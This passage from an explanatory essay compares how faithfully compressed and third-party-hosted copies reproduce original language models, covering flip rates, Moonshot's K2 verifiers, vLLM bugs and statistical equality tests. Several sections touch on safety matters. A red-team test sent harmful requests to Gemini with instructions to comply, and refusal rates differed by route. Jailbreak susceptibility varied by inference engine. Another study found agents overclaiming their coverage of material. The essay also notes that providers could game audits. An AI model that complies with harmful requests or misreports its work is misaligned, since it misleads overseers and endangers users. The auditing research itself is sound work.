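Most of that variation comes from averaging. Two texts of 100 tokens can each have an average KL divergence of 0.01, even if every token in the first has 0.01, while four tokens in the second have 0.25 each and the rest have zero. If changes at each token are proportional to the square root of its KL divergence, the second text should have only a fifth as many. Ordinary prose is closer to the first text, while maths solutions resemble the second because most of their tokens are nearly certain and the uncertainty is concentrated in a few.

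This matters most to a buyer comparing two sellers' reports. When Felicio compared copies of different models tested on different texts, the copy with the lower KL divergence changed more tokens in 11% of pairs. Ranking by total variation gave the wrong order in 1% of pairs. When both copies came from the same original and were tested on the same text, KL divergence ranked them correctly almost every time.

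### What a distance leaves out

The ratio of about one is an observed regularity. Felicio proves only that the most likely token cannot change unless the total variation at that position is at least half the gap between the top two probabilities, which is a much weaker guarantee. In the refund example the gap is 0.73, so a total variation of 0.10 could not have displaced "Deny". Across a whole text, the typical copy made only 16% of the changes that this rule permitted.

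The match seems to be close because compression disturbs a model's scores much as random noise would. A copy altered more systematically might not show the same match, and Felicio did not test distilled models.

Computer code gave mixed results. Felicio registered predictions in advance for eight of the original models on a new collection of Python solutions, and they held for all eight, with ratios of 0.98 to 1.05. In a later test on three new models, the ratio on code fell below one for two of them, with a median of 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo. Total variation slightly overstated the changes in those two models, which is safer for a buyer than understating them.

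A bigger limitation is that these changes in single tokens don't show whether the final answer changed, or whether it got better or worse. Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B that gave the same KL divergence on GSM8K and changed nearly the same share of tokens. One lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8.

In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in downloadable compressed models. They compared 28 versions of one Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a coding model, with their originals. KL divergence identified badly damaged versions well. Among the versions closest to the original, which are the ones people would consider using, its rank correlation with the number of flipped answers was 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. But its correlation with the overall score was zero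 for Qwen and too weak to distinguish from chance for Devstral.

A small KL divergence therefore gives someone who wants the best model little reason to choose a copy, but it is still useful evidence that the copy is faithful.

### Correctness Agreement

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose a simpler measure, Correctness Agreement, which is the share of questions that both models get right. In the opening example it is 74%. When both models have accuracy *a*, Correctness Agreement can range from 2*a* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to *a*. At 80% accuracy, the range is 60% to 80%.

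A low Correctness Agreement may only mean that the questions were hard. Two identical models that score 50% have a Correctness Agreement of 50%. The flip rate is the sum of the two accuracies minus twice the Correctness Agreement.

Rababah and colleagues compressed four models, with 3 to 8 billion weights each, to between 8 and 2 bits and tested them on three multiple-choice benchmarks. These are the results for Mistral-7B on ARC, a set of school science questions, with the flip rate worked out from the other columns:

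| Version | Accuracy | Correctness Agreement | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.8% | – | – |
| 8-bit | 71.0% | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| 6-bit | 71.0% | 68.2% | 15.4% |
| 5-bit | 71.0% | 67.9% | 16.0% |
| 4-bit | 71.2% | 68.0% | 16.0% |
| 3-bit | 69.4% | 66.7% | 16.8% |
| 2-bit | 68.2% | 65.3% | 18.4% |

The 5-bit and 4-bit rows are for the newer of the two formats tested at each size. The 6-bit version had the highest agreement, 68.2%, from which the paper infers a flip rate of 31.8%. That is about double the true rate, because the paper counts every question that both models got wrong as a flip.

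Nearly all of the damage in the table appears at 8 bits, and halving the precision again to 4 bits adds almost none. Dutta and colleagues found the opposite, with very few flips under the gentlest 8-bit scheme and more at 4 bits. If rounding were the main cause of the damage in the table, the 4-bit copies should be clearly worse than the 8-bit ones. Something else probably differed between the original and all of the copies, perhaps the software that ran them or the way it scored the options.

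The same doubt applies to the paper's most striking example. Vicuna-7B scored 52% on Winogrande both before and after compression to 6 bits, but both versions were right on only 29.4% of the questions, so about 45% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Winogrande questions have two options, so a score of 52% is barely better than guessing, and two models guessing independently would disagree on about half the questions. The example shows that equal scores can hide a lot of disagreement, but it isn't typical of compressed models on tasks they do well.

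Rababah and colleagues conclude that "no quantized model acts identically to its base parent". That is certainly true of the models they tested, and it fits the other evidence. Even the gentlest scheme that Dutta and colleagues tried flipped 0.04% of answers in its best result. Most buyers don't need identical behavior, but they do need to know how many answers change and which ones.

### Are flips on close calls harmless?

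A seller could reply that flips are mostly noise. If the original gave two options nearly equal probability, there was no firm answer for the replica to preserve, so it shouldn't matter which option the replica picks.

The best evidence for this comes from Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. They tested two of Cloudflare's decision models, which choose one option from a fixed list, such as the purpose of a customer's message. They put 31,275 public questions to the larger one and to four compressed versions of it:

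| Version | Changed decisions | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 264 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −22 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 520 | 241 | 208 | 71 | −33 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 |

Q4_K_M changed almost four times as many decisions as Q8_0, even though it looks like the most faithful version by score because it lost only six questions overall.

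Most of these changes were close calls. The original gave its chosen option a probability below 70% on only 17.7% of the questions, but those questions accounted for 79% to 99% of the changes, depending on the version. On the 19,233 questions where that probability was at least 90%, neither 8-bit version changed any decisions, Q4_K_M changed 4, and NVFP4 changed 28.

The seller's argument is therefore sound for some uses. If a shop uses the model to estimate what share of its messages are complaints, changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total, as they do in a benchmark score. Changes also matter little when both options are acceptable, or when the original would change its own answers as often if rerun. Such variation between runs explains little of the 4-bit result, since restarting the server or changing the software altered far fewer decisions than 4-bit compression did.

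The argument fails when something depends on the particular answers. Developers use regression tests to check that a system still does what it did before. If the shop recorded the original's answers to 1,000 requests and built its tests from them, the replica in the opening example would fail at least 120. Half of those would be improvements, but someone would still have to look at each one.

Replacing a model with one that scores the same can still harm individual customers. If the replica wrongly denies one customer a refund but correctly grants one that the original wrongly denied to someone else, the score stays the same, but the first customer is still worse off. A close call for the model can also be an important decision for the customer, because the model's confidence reflects how uncertain it is, not how much harm a mistake would do.

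Close calls aren't spread evenly across customers either. One benchmark in Blagojevich and Sunderland's study includes messages that fit none of the listed purposes. The 4-bit versions of the smaller model changed 2.0% to 2.6% of its decisions on those messages, compared with 0.2% on ordinary ones. A shop would want its model to pass these messages to a human, so the changes were concentrated where consistency mattered most.

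Long answers weaken the argument further. A multiple-choice answer can change only once, but a written answer can change at every token. If each token independently has a 0.5% chance of changing, a 200-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one change. Many changes only affect the wording, but a changed digit in a calculation can make everything after it wrong. *Exact on Paper* (2026), which tested methods for running models faster, found that answer length predicted flips about as well as the gap between the top options did.

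Dutta and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The same 8-bit compression of Llama 2 70B flipped 2.1% of answers on TriviaQA, which needs only a few words per answer, and 14.3% on GSM8K, where the model has to write out several steps. They attribute the difference to difficulty, but its effect is hard to separate from that of answer length because the harder task also needs longer answers.

In *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, d'Aloisio and colleagues (2026) asked models to repair 525 bugs from real Java projects and ran each project's tests on the results. Llama 3 8B produced repairs that passed the tests for 61 bugs and a 4-bit version did so for 58, but only 29 bugs were common to both. Some of the difference may be luck, because each model had ten attempts at every bug and its sampling was slightly random. Still, a developer who switched to the 4-bit version because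 its total was similar would have lost more than half of the original's repairs.

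## Do the same weights behave the same wherever they are run?

Compression changes some of a model's answers because it alters the weights. A provider that runs an open-weight model exactly as published should match the original more closely, because only the rounding should differ. But customers using Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2 found that it worked far better on some providers' servers than on others. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot AI acknowledged the problem and said there was no easy way to check for it.

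Many of the complaints were about tool calls. A tool is a function that a model can call and other software runs. With each request, the refund shop would send K2 a list of tools, such as one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund. Each tool has a schema that lists the details it needs and their format. K2 then writes either an ordinary reply or a tool call, which names a tool and gives details such as the order number and the amount. The provider's software finds the call in K2's output and passes it to the shop's program, which issues the refund.

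### The K2 Vendor Verifier

Moonshot AI's test sends each provider the same 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's official service. The test's public repository, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, defines two measures.

Trigger similarity measures whether the provider's copy calls a tool on the same requests as the official service. Suppose the official service calls a tool on 100 requests and the provider's copy does so on 90, of which 80 are the same requests. The copy's precision is 80/90, or 88.9%, and its recall is 80/100, or 80%. The test combines them into an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

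F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 84.2%

Schema accuracy is the share of the copy's tool calls that fit the schema. A refund call without an order number would fail.

The requests include whole conversations. In one example from EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an independent implementation, a user talks in riddles about wallpaper images, and K2 has tools for searching the web and fetching pages. The official service replied without using either tool, so a provider's copy that ran a search would count as a mismatch.

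No provider can expect an F1 of 100%, because K2's answers vary by chance. When Moonshot tested its official service against itself on K2-0905, the September 2025 version, the F1 averaged 84% and never fell below 82.7%. Moonshot therefore suggested a pass mark of 80%. At around 1,274 calls per run, an F1 of 84% means that the official service's decision changed on roughly 400 of the 4,000 requests when Moonshot repeated them.

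These are some of Moonshot's results for K2-0905 from 15 November 2025:

| Service | Trigger similarity (F1) | Tool calls | Valid calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (official) | Reference | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% |
| Moonshot Turbo (official) | 80% or more | 1,398 | 1,398 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 80% or more | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% |
| Chutes | 80% or more | 1,271 | 1,229 | 96.7% |
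| vLLM | 80% or more | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.0% |
| Baseten | 80% or more | 1,243 | 901 | 72.5% |
| Together | 80% or more | 1,266 | 911 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 544 | 84.5% |

vLLM is not a company but an open-source program that many providers use to run models. Moonshot published exact F1 scores only for services that missed the pass mark.

The two measures detect different faults. Groq's tool calls were all valid, but it often differed from the official service on when to call a tool. Together's choices of when to call one roughly matched the official service's, but more than a quarter of its calls were unusable. A single combined score would not have shown customers which problem to expect from each provider.

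The same provider could do well on one model and worse on another. DeepInfra had 100% schema accuracy on K2-0905 but 86.9% on K2 Thinking, a version that reasons at length before it answers.

The F1 score is also less demanding than it looks. On K2 Thinking, the official service scored only 76% against itself, and Moonshot set the pass mark at 73%. The official service called a tool on 1,958 of the 4,000 requests, so a provider that called one on every request would score 66%. Chutes made 3,657 calls, nearly twice as many as the official service, and scored 68.1%, missing the pass mark by only five points.

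Moonshot competes with the companies it tests, and its announcement of the results also promoted its own service. But it published the code and half of the requests, so others can check at least part of its work.

### Why vLLM lost a thousand tool calls

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer tracked down one set of failures. At the time, Moonshot's official service made 1,286 tool calls in the test and its Turbo service made 1,301, all of them valid. The engineer ran the published K2-0905 weights on vLLM and got 248 calls, of which 218 were valid. The weights were fine. Three faults in the software around them caused most of the damage.

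**A missing prompt suffix.** Before a model sees a conversation, a template turns it into one long text, with markers showing who wrote each part. The text should end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, but K2's template added it only if vLLM passed a particular setting. For security reasons, vLLM passed only settings that the template code listed by name. The code accepted this one through a catch-all for extra settings, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. The prompt then ended right after the user's message, and K2 tended to continue the conversation as plain text instead of answering.

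The engineer found this fault by building the prompt separately and sending the finished text to vLLM, which made most of the failures disappear. Moonshot then changed K2's configuration to list the setting by name.

**An empty field turned into text.** When K2 calls a tool, the message containing the call often has no other text. vLLM converted that empty text into a list containing one empty item. K2's template could handle only plain text, so it printed the list into K2's prompt as code, including the brackets. Moonshot changed the template to handle both forms.

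Each K2 tool call has an identifier, such as "functions.search:2". If earlier calls in the conversation came from another system and had identifiers like "search:0", K2 sometimes copied that style and wrote "search:2". vLLM's parser, the code that extracts calls from the output, looked for the tool's name after the full stop. When there was no full stop, the parser crashed and discarded the call, even if the rest was correct. Correcting the prompts made K2 write these identifiers less often, and the engineer proposed a more tolerant parser.

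After Moonshot's fixes, K2 on vLLM called tools on the right requests about as consistently as Moonshot's official service. Its F1 was 83.57%, about what the official service scores against itself. Schema accuracy was still only 76%. The report's table gives 1,007 valid calls and 318 invalid ones, while its text gives 971 and 316. The totals differ (1,325 and 1,287), so the two pairs may come from different runs. Moonshot's results use the table's figures.

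### The original was more than its weights

Most of the remaining errors occurred because K2 sometimes called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but was not on the list for the current request. For example, it might call an image generator that the customer's software no longer offered. No change to the prompts would fix this. K2 presumably did the same on Moonshot's servers, but a component there called the Enforcer stopped it.

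The Enforcer uses constrained decoding to rule out, at each step, every token that would lead to an undeclared tool. Moonshot's service also renamed the identifiers of earlier calls before passing them to K2, so the parser problem never occurred there. Neither the Enforcer nor the renaming was in the weights, so a provider that downloaded K2 and ran it faithfully would have got a worse product than the one Moonshot sold under the same name.

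This leaves some doubt about whether the original is the published weights or Moonshot's service. If it is the weights, the vLLM version after the fixes was a good replica, and the official service was an improved version. If it is the service, as the test assumes, providers have to add software to match it. Moonshot advises them to rename identifiers and constrain the output to fit the schema.

It also affects what we can conclude from a schema accuracy of 100%, because constrained decoding can force even a badly damaged model to produce valid calls. The shop's copy of K2 could fill in every field in the right format and still refund the wrong order. In Moonshot's K2-0905 results, six of the 16 services had a schema accuracy between 72% and 76%, which suggests that they shared a fault, probably the lack of an Enforcer. Turning one on would raise their schema accuracy to 100% without improving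 K2's choices.

Moonshot's two services didn't match each other either, much as IBM's own AT failed the Flight Simulator test. The gap between 1,286 and 1,301 calls in the vLLM report is small enough to be chance, but the later gap, between 1,274 and 1,398, probably isn't. An F1 of at least 80% means the two services made different decisions on at most 534 requests. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, the totals would typically differ by about 23 calls, not 124. The runs may have used different software or taken place at different times.

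### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Besides the problems with tool calls, many users reported odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which Moonshot published with its K2.6 model in 2026. A significant share of these cases involved the wrong decoding settings. In response, Moonshot enforced a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 on its own service. A top-p of 0.95 limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Moonshot then found subtler differences between providers that these settings did not explain.

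The Kimi Vendor Verifier, released with K2.6, therefore has six checks:

| Check | What the provider's copy has to do | Faults it should expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Enforce the required settings | Wrong temperature, top-p or other settings |
| OCRBench | Read text in images, in a five-minute test | A broken image pipeline |
| MMMU Pro | Answer questions about many kinds of image | Errors in preparing images for the model |
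| AIME 2025 | Solve competition maths problems with long answers | Errors in the stored results for earlier tokens, and damage from quantisation |
| K2VV ToolCall | Repeat the tool-call test | Calls on the wrong requests, or in the wrong format |
| SWE-Bench | Fix bugs in software, working as an agent | Failures in a complete coding task |

The maths problems are there to catch faults that short benchmarks can miss. Serving software saves work by storing intermediate results for tokens it has already processed in a KV cache. A small error in this cache may not matter in a one-word answer, but it can ruin a solution thousands of tokens long.

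Running all the checks one after another took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, or 240 processor-hours. A company that hosts large models can afford that, but it is a lot for a customer who only wants to compare five providers. Customers also can't run the whole set, because Moonshot did not release the SWE-Bench part, which depends on a sandbox (an isolated system for running the model's code safely).

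Moonshot says it will publish a leaderboard of providers and give them new models before release so that they can test their systems. It also works with vLLM and similar projects to fix faults in their software. These fixes may do more good than the testing, since one correction to vLLM reaches every provider that installs the new version.

### What a provider could pass while still differing

The tool-call test records whether the provider's copy called a tool, but not which tool it called or with what arguments. It therefore counts a match if the official service looks up an order and the copy refunds it, or if one refunds $40 and the other $400. The published data include the official service's full calls, which EvalScope keeps so that later versions of the test could compare them.

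For images and maths, Moonshot gives official scores of 91.0 on OCRBench, 78.8 on MMMU Pro and 98.4 on AIME. A provider can match these three averages even if many individual answers flip. None of the six checks tests how the copy refuses a request, words a complaint reply or reports its own mistakes.

Some of these differences are large. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether AI agents notice items planted in their working material and are honest about how much of the material they have covered. DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61% of the planted items when Baidu hosted it and 42% when Novita did. With only 50 runs per host, chance could account for part of the gap. A buyer who relied on tool-call results would have had no reason to suspect a difference between the hosts.

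Providers could also treat the test requests differently from real ones. Moonshot published 2,000 of its 4,000 requests together with the official responses, so a provider could store those answers. Keeping the other half private helps, because a provider that had stored only the public answers would do noticeably worse on the private half. But a provider that can recognise Moonshot's account, or the style of its requests, could still send those requests to a better server.

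*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) discusses the same weakness in a different test, which identifies models by their one-word answers to questions such as "Name a sound". A provider could forward the known questions to the genuine model, put the answers in a hidden prompt or train a cheaper model to imitate them. Parikh suggests keeping a changing set of secret questions but did not test any of these attacks or defences. Forwarding the questions would be easy enough, since Anthropic says Moonshot itself forwarded customers' requests to Claude.

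A public test can lose some of its value even if no provider cheats. If engineers fix only the problems the test reveals, their test results improve faster than their service does, as happened with PC clones and Flight Simulator.

### Other models, other faults

Like K2, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b performed differently depending on which provider ran it. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported a test in which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave each provider's copy the 2025 AIME maths exam 32 times. Six providers had a median score of 93.3%, while Amazon had 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0% and CompactifAI 36.7%.

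CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort even when the customer chose high. Azure fixed this, and five days after Willison's first report its score was 93.3% and Amazon's was 80.0%.

It is hard to tell from such comparisons how much is due to the software, because providers also use different chips and settings. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, kept everything else fixed. They ran the same weights on the same type of chip, at temperature zero and one request at a time, and changed only the inference engine, the program that runs the model. These are the scores of two models on the GSM8K maths problems:

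| Engine | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 78.5% | 91.7% |
| vLLM | 78.3% | 91.7% |
| SGLang | 78.2% | 91.7% |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% | 91.7% |
| LMDeploy | 73.5% | 91.8% |
| Ollama | 61.9% | 91.8% |

The choice of engine barely affected Qwen3 30B but lowered the DeepSeek model's score by up to 16.6 points. On Ollama, 27% of the DeepSeek model's answers differed from the reference. The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, also varied by 8.9 points between engines. Pape and colleagues traced the differences partly to default settings, which users can correct, and partly to numerical drift from the shortcuts that make the engines fast.

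*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing one component of a single engine, the code that computes attention (how tokens influence one another), altered the text on 39% to 55% of prompts. Most of those changes may be harmless rewording, but a buyer who needs identical answers would have to specify that component as well as the engine. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) reports that the measured distance between two engines, vLLM and SGLang, depended on the serving conditions about as much as on the prompt.

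Some differences between providers are also deliberate. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that hosts of the same model varied in how much text they accepted, which request formats they supported and how they reported errors. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that Azure filters content by default when it serves OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own service does not. Of the seven hosting providers the paper examined, only Together disclosed the numerical precision of each model.

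Hidden prompts are common as well. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of input tokens that providers reported with the number the official template should produce. The counts differed at 44% of 75 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model). Some of these providers were adding their own instructions before the customer's message. In such cases the weights may be unchanged, but a statistical test of the answers could still wrongly flag the model as swapped.

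Outright substitution seems to be rarer. Parikh checked 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and 92 gave answers that best matched the model they were listed as running. One endpoint listed as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was evidently running Google's Gemma 4. Its responses identified it as Gemma, and it charged for exactly the number of tokens Gemma would use. The provider insisted it was serving Meta's official release, but the endpoint soon disappeared from OpenRouter.

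Another endpoint, for Kimi K2.5, behaved like the real model with its reasoning turned off. Even endpoints that pass can differ in this way. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned before nearly every answer at 11 of its 15 endpoints, never at three, and on 38% of calls at one.

Hosting seems to have improved, at least for popular new models. Artificial Analysis (2026) now tests providers on tool calling, hard reasoning and long documents, and compares their scores with those of its own installation of the official weights. In August, most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from this reference. But some hosts of GLM-5.2 scored half the reference or less on hard reasoning because they cut answers off too early, and some copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析*, which compares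 11 providers of a later Moonshot model, accuracy ranged from 95% to 101% of the reference.

These scores are averages, so they can hide a large drop on one test. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* weights the three tests equally. A provider whose tool calling fell from 37% to 22% but who matched the reference on the other two tests would still score about 86% overall.

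### One name, two ways of refusing

The most worrying example concerns refusals. In June 2026, a researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview through OpenRouter and directly to Google at the same time, with the same visible settings, and posted the results on an online forum. A panel of 11 AI graders judged that the model had complied harmfully with 57% of the requests sent through OpenRouter and 12% of those sent directly to Google.

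Chance does not explain the gap. By a stricter measure, which counted only answers with an explicit marker of acceptance, the OpenRouter route accepted 51 requests that the Google route refused, and there were none the other way round. When the researcher sent both copies of each request through OpenRouter, there were nine disagreements in each direction. Nearly all of the original gap came from requests of middling severity, such as fraud and hacking. Of the 14 most dangerous requests, one route accepted two and the other accepted one.

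OpenRouter offered two routes to the model, labelled Vertex and AI Studio. Both reported the same dated version of Gemini, but Vertex accepted 27 requests and AI Studio accepted two. About one in ten of AI Studio's refusals cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the researcher's prompt, while none of Vertex's did. The rule appeared in 73% of refusals when the researcher used Google's service directly.

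Google has not released Gemini's weights, so nobody outside the company can check whether the two routes used the same ones. A hidden prompt or a different version of the model could explain the difference, and the route labels come from OpenRouter. The test was also unusual because its instructions told the model to comply even with harmful requests and said that the conversation would be used for training. Ordinary requests might show a smaller gap, or none. But a safety evaluator who tested one route could not have assumed that the result applied to the other, even though both had the same model name and version number.

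The result also changed over time on a single route. Over twelve days, OpenRouter's version accepted 57, 57, 35, 39 and then 19 of the same 100 requests. The researcher ran the requests only once on each date, so the exact pattern of the decline is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall that large.

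## Can a statistical test tell a replica from the original?

The researcher in the Gemini test sent each of the 100 requests twice through the same route. In 18 of the pairs, one answer complied with the request and the other did not. A perfect replica's answers would have differed from the model's in this way about as often.

Statistical tests compare how much the replica's outputs differ from the original's with how much the original's own outputs vary. The tests don't require an answer key, so they can use refund requests, complaint letters or poems as easily as exam questions.

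### The original against itself

Part of the variation is sampling luck, which matters less as the number of samples grows. If the shop puts the same refund request to its original model 1,000 times on Monday and 1,000 times on Tuesday, the number of refunds will typically differ by about nine. The replica that approves 14.2% of requests instead of 4.2% would grant about 100 more, far more than sampling luck would explain. With only ten requests, though, the original grants no refunds 65% of the time and the replica 22% of the time, so a run without refunds is weak evidence about which model produced it.

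Server conditions also cause variation, and taking more samples under the same conditions won't reveal it. Pape and colleagues repeated every run twelve times when they compared inference engines at temperature zero. On the reference engine, Qwen3 Thinking 30B scored 71.7% every time on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On vLLM it averaged 69.3%, and single runs typically differed from that average by 2.6 points. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, and its probabilities for the next token fluctuated around an average.

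A fair baseline therefore includes answers the original gave at different times, and on every chip and engine the tester considers acceptable. Deciding which chips and engines to accept takes judgement. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that unaltered Qwen3 30B weights running on Hugging Face's software differed from a vLLM reference about as much as a copy with a compressed KV cache did. They considered the difference too large to be harmless noise and left the Hugging Face runs out of their main baseline. If they had included those runs, the copy with the compressed cache would have had to pass the test too.

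### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text from the two models. It has four steps:

1. Choose prompts that represent the intended use.
2. Send each prompt several times to both models, with the same settings.
3. Measure whether answers resemble others from the same model more than they resemble answers from the other model.
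4. Shuffle the labels that show which model wrote each answer, and count how often the shuffled labels give a difference at least as large.

The third step needs a way to score how similar two answers are, known as a string kernel. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. This is closely related to the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where they differ. The test then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

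MMD = average similarity within the original's answers + average similarity within the replica's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If the models are identical, all three averages should be about equal and the MMD should be close to zero. Suppose each model answers one refund request four times, in three words:

| Original | Replica |
|---|---|
| We must decline | We can refund |
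| We must refuse | We can help |
| We must decline | We can refund |
| We must refuse | We must refuse |

The original's answers form six pairs, with 14 matching words in total, or 2.33 per pair. The replica's six pairs have 10 matches, or 1.67 per pair. The 16 pairs with one answer from each model have 22 matches, or 1.375 per pair. The MMD is 2.33 + 1.67 − 2 × 1.375 = 1.25.

To find out whether 1.25 is large, the tester pools all eight answers. If the models are the same, the real choice of which four answers to label "original" should look like any other. There are 70 ways to label the answers, and ten of them give an MMD of 1.25 or more. The p-value is therefore 10/70, or 14%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. If the replica's last answer had been "We can help", only two of the 70 labellings would have given an MMD at least as large as the real one, and the p-value would have been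 2.9%.

Real tests have far too many labellings to list, so the software shuffles the labels at random hundreds of times. It compares answers only with others to the same prompt, then averages over the prompts. A tester who can easily run the original can instead draw two fresh sets of answers from it, compute their MMD, and repeat this many times to see how large the MMD gets when both sets come from the original. Gao and colleagues did this 1,000 times in their main simulations.

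Counting matches by position can miss differences between models. Suppose the original answers "refund granted" half the time and "request denied" the other half, while the replica answers "refund denied" and "request granted" half the time each. The models never give the same answer, but each word appears at each position equally often in both, so the true MMD is zero. Some similarity measures would catch every difference, but they need many more samples. Gao and colleagues chose the Hamming version because it found common alterations with the fewest samples.

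The evaluation covered five Llama and Mistral models and used 25 prompts that asked them to continue Wikipedia passages in five languages. The altered copies had lower numerical precision or a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With ten answers per prompt, the test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%, so a typical altered copy would still have passed about one time in four.

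Some changes were harder to find than others:

- The test had much less power to distinguish 16-bit copies from 32-bit originals. Few buyers would object to that change.
- It detected nearly every swap of one model for an entirely different one, but related Llama models escaped about a quarter of the time.
- Fine-tuning (further training) on computer code changed a model's Wikipedia continuations enough for the test to detect it more than half the time, even after one pass through the training data.

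Power also fell when the test compared characters instead of tokens, as it must when a provider returns only text.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024. They accepted either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version of Meta's weights as the original, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both. Eleven of the 31 failed. Perplexity failed on all four models, while Azure and Together passed on every model tested. Liang co-founded Together, though the paper says no audited provider saw the work before publication.

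Three of the 11 passed on the Wikipedia prompts and failed only on coding or chat prompts. A buyer who wanted a coding model but tested it only on Wikipedia text could have approved a copy that differed from the original on coding prompts.

The test doesn't show why a copy failed. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B continued a book reference three times with the same publisher and year, "St. Martin's Press, 1988", while the reference model's continuations varied. This suggests that something had made Perplexity's output less random. By MMD, this copy was as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, even though Perplexity may have been using the genuine weights.

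### The rank-based uniformity test

Few ordinary customers send the same prompt ten times, so a dishonest provider could watch for repeats and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sending each prompt to the provider only once. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, so they look like normal traffic. A provider could still recognise the tester's account, but not from the content of any one request.

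The tester must have the original's weights. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the provider, generates 100 from the original, and scores all 101. To score an answer, the tester uses the original's probabilities to rank all possible tokens at each position from most to least likely. The score is the average natural logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the answer used. If a three-token answer used the original's first, first and third choices, its score would be (0 + 0 + 1.10) / 3 = 0.37. A higher score means that the answer used tokens that were less likely under the original.

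The test then finds where the provider's answer ranks among the other 100. If 62 of them have lower scores and none tie with it, its rank is 0.62. If the provider is running the same model, its answer is another draw from the same distribution and is as likely to come 5th as 50th or 95th. Over many prompts, the ranks should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the provider's model tends to write text that is unlikely under the original, too many ranks will be near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard formula, measures how far the ranks are from an even spread.

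Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the MMD test, giving each 100 answers from the provider. They varied the share of requests that the provider sent to an altered copy from none to all, and averaged the power over that whole range:

| Alteration | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
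| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompts (Mistral and Gemma) | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

The rank-based test scored no better than about 0.05 on 8-bit Mistral and Gemma, which is what a test that can't detect any difference would score at the 5% threshold used. It did detect fine-tuning within the first pass through 500 training examples, whether they were harmless or harmful. It was also the strongest of the methods tested when the provider substituted a completely different model.

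The choice of prompts also affected the rank-based test. On coding tasks, its score for 4-bit Gemma fell from 0.392 to 0.136, and the MMD test did slightly better. Like the MMD test, the rank-based test can miss changes that don't affect what it measures. Two different answers can be equally probable under the original, and a replica that replaced one with the other would produce the same ranks.

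### Behaviour shift auditing

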